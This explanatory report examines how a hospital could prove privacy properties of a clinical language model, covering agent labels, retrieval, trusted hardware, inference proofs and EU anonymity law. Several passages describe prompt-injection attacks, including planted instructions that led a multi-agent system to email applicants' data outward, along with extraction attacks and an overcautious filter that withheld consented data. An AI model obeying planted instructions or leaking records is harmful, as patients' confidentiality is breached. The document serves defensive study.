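Differential privacy covers the letters the hospital trains on, but not the records its model reads on the wards. For those records, the hospital could assume that the model may output anything it has read, and prove properties of the ordinary software and hardware around the model rather than the model itself, such as which records reach it and where its output can go. Feng and Stiller's output filter is a simple example, since its one-line proof holds whatever the model computes.

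### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data and updates the labels as a program combines the data. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as programs that open records or send emails. The model proposes each action, and separate software decides whether to carry it out by applying fixed rules to the labels.

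Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, because a web page or an outside email may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent to follow (prompt injection). When the agent combines several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result:

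readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

The result is trusted only if every source is trusted.

Suppose Mrs Smith's record lists Dr Patel, Dr Lee and Mrs Smith as readers, and an internal treatment guide lists all the hospital's doctors as readers. Dr Patel asks the agent to summarise the record using the guide and email the summary to Dr Lee. The agent reads both documents, so only the people on both lists, Dr Patel and Dr Lee, may read the summary. Dr Lee is one of them, so the software sends the email.

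Dr Patel then asks for a letter to Mrs Smith's employer confirming a month's absence. The agent has read the record, so its letter may go only to people who may read the record. The employer may not, so the software blocks the email. It would block the email even if the letter contained only two dates, because the rule uses only the labels, not the text. Dr Patel could read the letter and approve it. Or the hospital could store the dates of absence in a separate field that employers may read, and start a new session in which the agent reads only that field.

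Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from flowing directly to places where outsiders can read it. This is weaker than non-interference, because the agent's choice of actions can still depend on the secret. If the agent opens a guide to HIV drugs right after opening Mrs Smith's record, anyone who can see the sequence of tool calls learns something about her. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the length of network messages. To prevent every such influence, the system would in effect have to refuse any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read a secret.

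Data must also keep its labels when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a method that stops untrusted data from changing an agent's plan. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database and the second summarised the result, and neither changed its plan. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In a larger test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0% when untrusted data was sent through a separate channel. These tests covered only attempts to change an agent's actions and included no rules about who could read the data.

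### What the rules cost

Nobody can tell exactly which inputs influenced a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that every piece of data eventually carries every label, which defeats the purpose of tracking labels. This problem is known as label explosion. An agent that had read twenty patients' records could send its output only to someone allowed to read all twenty.

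Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by storing restricted data in variables. The agent sees only a variable's name and can pass that name to a tool without changing its own label. Their system stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Under the same rules, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model.

In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to agents that run commands on a computer. Their software records which files and network addresses each command uses. It holds back file changes until it has checked them and checks each network request before sending it. They tested GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks. For the attacks, they assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text, so those results don't depend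 on the model's ability to resist.

| | Unrestricted agent | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, with nobody to approve actions | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, with nobody to approve actions | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Tasks completed, with an ideal approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the failures came from tasks that combined confidential and untrusted data. The agent completed 21 of 27 such runs with an approver and 6 of 27 without one. An agent on the wards would often handle both kinds of data, for instance when it reads an outside referral alongside a patient's record. The approver in the test also made no mistakes, whereas Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its programming agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

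The hospital would probably lose more usefulness than the table suggests. In this test, the agent could send confidential data anywhere as long as everything it had read was trusted. That rule is sensible against planted instructions, because the user presumably intended the disclosure. But Dr Patel's request and Mrs Smith's record are both trusted, so the rule would have let the agent send the employer the letter with the diagnosis in it. The hospital needs the stricter rule from the example, which Kim and colleagues expect to require more approvals.

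Agents can recover some of the lost usefulness by planning around the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems with fixed rules completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. The paper's agent knows the labels and can ask a person to vouch for an untrusted document once, instead of asking for approval of every action that follows from it. For an emailed list of ten jobs, the person makes one decision instead of ten. The agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than Costa and colleagues' system. The researchers deliberately offered no such shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

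### Keeping records away from the model

A simpler method is to leave patient letters out of training and store them in an ordinary database. When a doctor asks a question, the software retrieves only letters the doctor is allowed to open and adds them to the context. If another patient's letter is in neither the weights nor the context, it cannot affect the reply, a property called non-interference. Proving this requires no analysis of the model.

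The proof requires the software to check permissions before any text reaches the model and to keep different users' caches apart. It also depends on the access lists being correct. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for checking the permissions of everyone in a conversation, and notes that the lists change over time and can be wrong. If a list gives a former ward doctor access to Mrs Smith's record, the software will allow that access even when it works as designed.

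Deleting data from a retrieval system is easier than deleting it from a model's weights, but it can still fail. Retrieval software usually represents each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that it can search by meaning. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that embeddings marked as deleted can remain in the search index, and that an attacker can turn them back into text until the operator rebuilds the index.

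If the hospital still wants to train on real letters, it could train a separate LoRA for each group of users, such as the staff of one clinic. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses secret keys in the prompt to select which LoRA to use. As the paper acknowledges, this controls which LoRA is used but not what it has learned, so anyone with the clinic's key could try to extract the letters of any patient there. *FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the same idea to larger parts of a model. Data owners train these parts separately on their own data, and an operator can include or exclude each part without retraining. Adding them to a part trained on public data improved results by 41% on average.

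Separate models are hard to scale to detailed permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they need more computation and maintenance as the number of roles grows. Access to hospital records differs from patient to patient, so matching these permissions exactly could require a separate LoRA for every patient. Retrieval handles such permissions much more easily.

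### Blocking attention between trust levels

A single prompt may still mix instructions, a doctor's question and documents from several sources. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a barrier inside the model that requires no retraining. Each token gets a trust level based on its source. System instructions rank highest, followed by users, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature reveals any attempt to change the level. During each attention step, the software sets the scores between certain pairs of positions to minus infinity. Softmax turns these scores into exactly zero, so nothing passes directly between the two positions.

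The theorem concerns a token p with lower trust than a token q. If e_p is the list of numbers that represents p at the start, and H_q is the final activation at q, then

∂H_q / ∂e_p = 0

Changing the less trusted token does not affect the more trusted position. The proof relies on attention being the only step that moves information between positions. Closing every direct route from lower to higher trust also closes indirect routes through other tokens.

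However, the published formula closes the routes in the other direction. It blocks attention when

trust of the position that reads < trust of the position it reads from

This rule stops a web page from drawing on the system instructions, but it still lets a later system instruction draw on the web page, which the theorem excludes. The proof works only if the inequality is reversed. It also assumes that every layer has the barrier, but Gupta describes replacing 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 decoder layers.

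Even a corrected theorem would add little in the usual case, where each position in the model reads only earlier text, so instructions at the start of a prompt are already unaffected by anything after them. The theorem also protects trusted text from untrusted text, while the hospital needs to keep secrets in trusted text from reaching the wrong reader. Gupta lists this as a goal but proves nothing about it. Two patients' records would both have the trust level of documents, and the method does not address attacks within one level. It also does not restrict anything the model memorized in its weights.

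In tests, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded. This is some evidence that the software blocks known attacks, but it does not fix the proof. Replies took about 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

Permissions and labels do not protect the data if an administrator can replace the software or copy the server's memory. This is a particular concern if the hospital rents its servers. The trusted execution environments used in some private training systems can guard against both, because they encrypt their memory and let a remote user check which program is running.

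This check, called attestation, begins when the program loads. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The chip then uses a built-in key to sign the hash together with a random number from the user's software and a new encryption key. The user's software checks the chip maker's signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's record so that only the protected program can read it.

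The signature covers only what the hardware measured. If the program loads the model's weights later, it must check their hash, or the user will not know which model is running. Someone also has to read the approved program's code to check, for example, whether it logs prompts.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a deployed service of this kind. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's Apple device. The device encrypts each request for servers whose signed measurements match software in a public log, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Apple designed the servers to delete the data after replying and to prevent its own administrators from reading it. Users still have to trust the hardware, which Apple also supplies.

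For other operators, overhead is becoming less of an obstacle. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) cites a figure of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 processors, although only certain Nvidia hardware supports the feature.

The remaining assumptions are harder to check. The chip must have no flaw that exposes its memory, and its signing key must stay secret, because anyone with the key can forge an attestation. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel processors. An operator may also learn about the data from side channels, such as the time a reply takes, its encrypted length, or the pattern of memory use. If letters about one illness are usually longer, an operator could use their length to guess the illness without decrypting them.

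Under these assumptions, attestation can therefore support claims of confinement and program identity. But the protected hardware will run the approved program even if that program puts Mrs Smith's diagnosis in the letter to her employer.

### Proofs of which model answered

Cryptography can establish which model produced a reply without relying on a special chip. The hospital first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, it creates a proof that the committed weights produced the output from the given input. A regulator can check the proof with much less computation than running the model requires.

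Creating a full proof is very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more, and cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for the hospital's 10,000 daily replies would take 2,500 hours of computation.

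Their own method checks only part of the calculation. The operator commits to all the activations from a run, and the checker follows a random path from the output back to the input, recomputing one activation per layer. This cuts the time to create a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The security argument covers only cases where the operator runs a substantially different model, so a small change might escape detection. The method also reveals some activations, so the hospital would have to limit who could perform the check.

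Guo and colleagues save computation by proving only a random sample of replies, which slows the service by about 1%. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, for example by using a cheaper model. If a check detects only 1% of dishonest replies, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of detection. Sampling can therefore catch a provider that cheats regularly to save money, but it would almost certainly miss one that tampered with a single patient's letter.

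In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the user encrypt the prompt and hide a few test tokens in it. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them, and the user compares the resulting scores with known values. Even one step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471 on the paper's scale, while rounding differences in honest runs reached at most 10.9. A variant with added noise was about 15 times faster than a full proof for one pass of Llama-2-7B. The method assumes public weights, so the hospital could not use it for a model trained on patients' letters.

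A proof of training would cover an earlier step. The hospital would commit to its training data, the program and the random numbers, then prove that they produced the final weights. If Mrs Smith's letters were not in the committed data, the regulator would know that fine-tuning had not used them. The slowdown that Ge and colleagues reported for private training suggests that such a proof is infeasible for the hospital's model. Anchuri and colleagues point out that slow proofs are easier to tolerate for training because it happens rarely, although training also takes much more computation than generating a reply.

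None of these proofs covers the content of a reply. If the committed model discloses a diagnosis, the proof that it produced the text is still valid.

### What a permitted reply can contain

Suppose Dr Patel has permission to open Mrs Smith's record, and the hospital has verified both the hardware and the model. The model can still put anything from the record into its reply to Dr Patel. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary permission rules do little to constrain a model's output once the model has the context. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, although their software could also check them.

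An attacker can still extract hidden facts when a filter blocks copied phrases. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. They also surveyed 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it.

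*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with a judgement about content. Its system, FlowSeal, intercepts every message an agent tries to send. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a second language model compares the message with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". The paper's theorem is that protected content reaches an unauthorised recipient only if this second model wrongly classifies a message as "safe".

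FlowSeal was tested against attacks that looked like ordinary office work. In one, an outsider gave the agent a mixture of true and false statements about a person's health and asked it to delete the errors, so the remaining statements revealed the truth. In another, the outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In the shared-document attack, 52.2% of the sensitive items leaked even when the agent was instructed to follow strict consent rules, compared with 0.5% with FlowSeal. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

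This result depended on the second model's judgement. The agent completed no harmless tasks when the researchers replaced that judgement with a rule blocking every message to an unknown recipient, and leakage rose to 24.9% when they allowed all such messages. The second model also made mistakes, especially when a message paraphrased a record. Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

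FlowSeal was also overcautious. In a separate test, the people whose data it protected were willing to consent to legitimate requests, but the agent disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under other defences.

The system can limit how much a reply reveals by restricting its form, without judging its content. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but one bit is enough to reveal whether Mrs Smith has HIV. The letter to her employer can be a form with two dates, but a referral to Dr Lee needs free text about her illness. If her record also mentions her sister's diagnosis, someone has to judge whether Dr Lee needs to know it.

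## What do regulators, courts and auditors accept as evidence?

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to information about identifiable people, so it covers every record the model reads on the wards. It covers the model's weights only if they still contain patients' data and so aren't anonymous. In that case the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping them, and Mrs Smith's right to erasure may extend to the model.

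### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that it is not, and that regulators should judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

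1. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data from the model's replies, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant too.

Both conditions take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost and time of an attack, what the attacker can find out elsewhere, and current and developing technology. Regulators should also consider people who were not meant to have access. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, because fewer attacks are realistic.

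The hospital's model would probably fail because many hospital staff could look up appointment details, and such details made a similar model from Ronaghi and colleagues repeat patients' notes.

### How the legal test differs from a proof

Feng and Stiller's guarantee specifies a limit on the probability of a leak, an exact rule for judging whether an output is a leak, and the set of prompts covered. The legal test specifies none of these. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so a regulator has to decide whether a probability of one in a million is small enough. The test also ignores attacks that nobody could reasonably be expected to try, whereas a proof has to cover every attack in its domain.

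In some respects the legal test is stricter. It applies to each person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. If a model trained on 26,948 patients always revealed one patient's data and never anyone else's, the average probability of disclosure would be about 0.004%, but the model would fail. The test also covers attackers who have the weights. And although a theorem about fixed weights stays true, a model can stop being anonymous without changing, because an attack that once needed a research laboratory may become easy to carry out.

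Regulators can consider many kinds of evidence, including code reviews, attack tests, how the developer chose and filtered the training data, and whether it used differential privacy. The EDPB treats no single item on its list as conclusive. Differential privacy would help the hospital, but under the limits Che and colleagues derived, ε = 4 alone cannot establish that the risk is insignificant for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The EDPB accepts a passed attack test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks tested.

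The burden of proof falls on the developer. If the hospital claims that its model is anonymous but its documents don't show that its measures were effective, the regulator can find that it failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a letter from the model. This partly makes up for the weakness of clean tests, which can miss a prompt that leaks data.

The answer may also depend on who holds the model. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, state that data can be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), traces this approach to a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).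 A company that receives the hospital's weights could perhaps argue that it has no realistic way to connect anything in them to a patient, but this would be hard to argue if the model writes out names and dates of birth.

### The French method

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) is the English version, dated January 2026. Bouguettaya, in *France*, dates the original guidance to July 2025. The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorized personal data. Most of them apply to the hospital:

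| Warning sign | The hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Names, exact dates or other identifying details in the training data | Present, unless staff removed them |
| Rare or unusual records | Patients with rare illnesses |
| Repeated text | Clinicians copy paragraphs between letters |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | Nine billion parameters, a few years of letters |
| Overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely | The hospital would have to measure it |
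| No privacy guarantee in training | Ordinary fine-tuning has none |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | Yes |
| Generating text similar to the training data | This is what the model is for |
| Published attacks on similar models | The experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues |

One sign can be enough to require attack tests. In one of the CNIL's examples, a network needs testing even though it produces no text. It learns to recognise household appliances from records of electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, and an attacker can use that difference to work out which homes were in the data.

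The CNIL warns that a model without these signs may still have memorized data, and that their absence never rules out the need for an attack test. It says the same of quick trials with a few prompts, which can reveal memorization but cannot rule it out.

For the attack tests, the CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks before trying harder ones. In its main example, which is close to our case, a hospital trains a language model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports with patients' names replaced by codes. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that attackers could extract the reports as easily as the personal data in the public text, or it can try harder attacks and estimate the risk to the reports separately, which affects the safeguards it will need.

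Stopping is the cautious choice, because the hospital then protects the reports as if they had already leaked. Continuing gives a more precise estimate, but also more chances to mistake a failed attack for evidence of safety. Attacks also don't fall on a single scale of difficulty. As the planted secrets of Che and colleagues showed, an auditor who has moved on to sophisticated attacks may still have missed an easy one. The CNIL cautions that resistance to one technique does not establish with certainty whether a model will resist another.

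A developer whose model fails may still be able to build a system whose use falls outside the GDPR as far as the training data is concerned. Users must be unable to reach or reconstruct the model, and restrictions on access and output must make extraction very unlikely. The CNIL always requires attack tests on such a system, and it does not accept contracts that forbid misuse as a substitute for technical protection. Evidence from commercial models supports this caution. Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost a whole novel from one such model, although they had to get around its safeguards first.

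Because a model can pass wrongly, the CNIL also recommends that developers recheck their analysis as attacks improve. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours, and tell the patients if the risk to them is high. The CNIL can order the developer to retrain or delete the model. But a developer that did a thorough analysis and could not have foreseen the new attack may escape liability.

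### A shared testing tool

Few hospitals could carry out such tests alone. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) listed three obstacles: the research on attacks was scattered, much of the code needed a lot of work before a company could use it, and there was no standard way to run the tests. In June 2025, the CNIL and three partners started a project to help. Inria, a public research institute, led the scientific work, and PEReN, a government unit that studies digital platforms, wrote most of the software. The third partner was the cybersecurity agency ANSSI.

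In March 2026, the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026) invited organisations to test the PANAME library. About thirty companies did. According to Aubard's *PANAME* (2026), the CNIL called their feedback very positive, though the companies also suggested improvements. The partners announced the first public version on 7 December 2026, and the CNIL put it online the next day.

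PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) is an open-source software library. An audit connects to the model, prepares the data sets, runs an attack, calculates measures of risk and writes a report. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*, the attacks include:

- membership inference
- data reconstruction, which tries to rebuild training data
- attribute inference, which tries to work out a missing detail about someone, such as a diagnosis

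The library supports black-box and white-box tests. It can connect to commercial models through an OpenAI-style interface and to open models stored in a common file format, so the hospital could run it on its own computers without sending any letters outside.

Aubard reports that the CNIL, which helped make the tool, states that a negative result does not definitively rule out a leak. Positive feedback from companies doesn't show how many leaks the tool misses, either. Measuring that would take experiments with known secrets, like those of Feng and Stiller.

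A standard tool makes audits easier to compare, but developers could keep adjusting a model until it passes. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions failed and keep some tests of its own that developers have not seen.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

Not every regulator has accepted that a model's weights can contain personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Discussion Paper* (HmbBfDI, 2024), published five months before the EDPB's opinion, concludes that language models store no personal data. On this view, Mrs Smith could ask the hospital to correct or erase the system's inputs and outputs, but her rights would not apply to the model itself.

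Hamburg's first argument is about how models represent text. In its example, a sentence about a woman called Mia Müller, the name enters the model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts numbers that make some fragments more likely to follow others. Hamburg argues that no fragment describes her and that the numbers record patterns of language. It contrasts both with the identifiers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, whose purpose is to point to a particular thing or person. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key restores all of the training data.

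Hamburg's second argument relies on the Court's earlier case law, under which data is personal only if someone can identify the person by means that are legal and don't take disproportionate time, money or labour. Hamburg considers attacks on language models too demanding for ordinary users, and possibly illegal. It adds that a reply can match the training data by coincidence, and that checking this requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

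The point about coincidence is sound, and is why researchers compare training texts with matched controls. But the argument from fragments is insufficient, because a letter saved on an ordinary disk also consists of small units that mean nothing separately. The test should be whether the letter can be recovered from those units together.

A simple calculation shows how they can. Suppose a model that never trained on Mrs Smith's letter gives the tokens in a 50-token passage from it an average probability of 1/4. The whole passage then has probability 4⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so specifying it would take about 100 more bits of information. If training on the letter raises the passage's probability to 0.001, or about 2⁻¹⁰, specifying it takes only about 10 more bits. Both models have learned the general patterns of medical letters, so the other 90 bits must have come from the letter, and they are now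 in the weights.

The argument that extracting personal data takes too much effort has become less convincing. Hamburg acknowledged that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, and the hospital's model is fine-tuned. The hospital also has the original letters, so it can easily check a match. The lack of a key that restores the whole training set doesn't help either, because the EDPB's test concerns each person separately.

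Unlike Hamburg, the EDPB holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a different mathematical form, and that a model is not anonymous if someone can extract the data by reasonable means. Some other German authorities also disagree with Hamburg. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Baden-Württemberg's regulator considers that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) sides with Hamburg, arguing in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025) that language models are not conventional databases and store no data.

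The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position in between in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, and asks for each application how likely anyone is to use that prompt. This fits the clinical experiment, in which the results depended heavily on what the attacker already knew.

The dispute also affects the model that the hospital downloaded. Bortnikov and Gosten, two of the federal commissioner's staff, note in their presentation *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026) that one Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Removing every personal detail from so much text is very difficult, so they advise assuming, when in doubt, that some remain in the training data. Hamburg would let the hospital use the model even if the developer had collected that data unlawfully. The EDPB would expect the hospital to check appropriately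 first, for instance whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. The joint conference of German data protection authorities, the DSK, has since named the handling of data memorized in models as a possible subject for legislation.

### Two court rulings on memorized works

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a model can contain a copy of a copyrighted work. Different laws govern sensitive data, but whether a model contains it is much the same factual question.

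In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that manages the rights of composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court compared the replies with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. It held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the lyrics were stored only as numerical values. It held that the replies also infringed copyright. The judgment was open to appeal.

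A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself. One remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. The judge held that it was not, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty had argued that storage was unnecessary if the training involved copying, and the judge later gave it permission to appeal on this point.

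The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had replies from the model that matched the songs, while the London judge found that the model did not contain the pictures. The London ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that a model contains no copy of a text it can recite.

The Munich court did not need access to the model's weights, which is encouraging for a patient who can only log in and use the model. But the court's reasoning works best for long, distinctive texts, and less well for template phrases or a one-word diagnosis. Mrs Smith would need stronger evidence, such as a comparison with letters that the hospital had kept out of training. Only the hospital could easily provide that.

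### What auditors are allowed to see

A European data protection authority can compel a company to provide information and access to its premises and equipment, whereas an independent auditor sees only what the company agrees to show.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more access. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for prompts that produce harmful output, examine activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. An auditor with the training data and documentation can look for weaknesses in how the developer built the model.

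Later experiments give this argument mixed support. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, a black-box tool was best at finding hidden behaviour. For leaks of training data, the training records may be more useful to an auditor than the weights, because it is hard to tell a memorized phone number from an invented one without the records. White-box access is most useful for measuring exact probabilities and checking whether a deletion worked.

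Developers have good reasons to be careful, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards, and because training methods are trade secrets. For the hospital, giving an auditor the weights may itself disclose patients' letters.

One solution is for auditors to work on site, on the developer's computers, and leave without copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly calls for deep access to confidential information under strict security. Working on site lets auditors follow up unexpected findings, but they have to trust that the developer has given them the right model, and the developer can watch which tests they run.

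In 2025, researchers proposed an alternative in which the developer loads the weights into a trusted execution environment, the auditor loads the tests, and the hardware releases only the results, with attestation of which model and program produced them. The auditor never sees the weights. The developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees the prompts. If the program returns only "pass" or "fail" for each of 1,000 tests, it reveals at most 1,000 bits. A model with nine billion 16-bit parameters takes up 144 billion bits, so the auditor could not reconstruct it from the results.

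Even a few bits of output could disclose a diagnosis, so both sides would have to inspect the test program before it ran. A program agreed in advance also cannot follow up on a surprising reply the way a person can. A sensible audit might use sealed tests to check each update routinely and an on-site visit when a test fails.

### What the law requires of outside audits

The GDPR doesn't require an independent audit of every model. The EDPB accepts document reviews by the developer's own staff or by outsiders. Under the French method, the developer runs the attack tests and must keep the results for the regulator. The hospital could therefore meet its obligations with tests that no outsider had repeated, provided they were thorough enough.

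Some supervision takes place before a product reaches the public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, when such cases increased significantly. Companies voluntarily discuss their plans with the regulator, which tries to identify serious risks and influence the design before launch. These discussions are separate from the DPC's formal inquiries. They can prevent a leak that a later audit would only discover, but they do not independently test the finished model.

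The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, also provides for independent outside evaluation in many cases. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leakage of personal data is not on the list, though a developer might have to assess it as a large-scale risk to fundamental rights. A thorough outside audit under the code could therefore include no attempt to extract personal data from the model.
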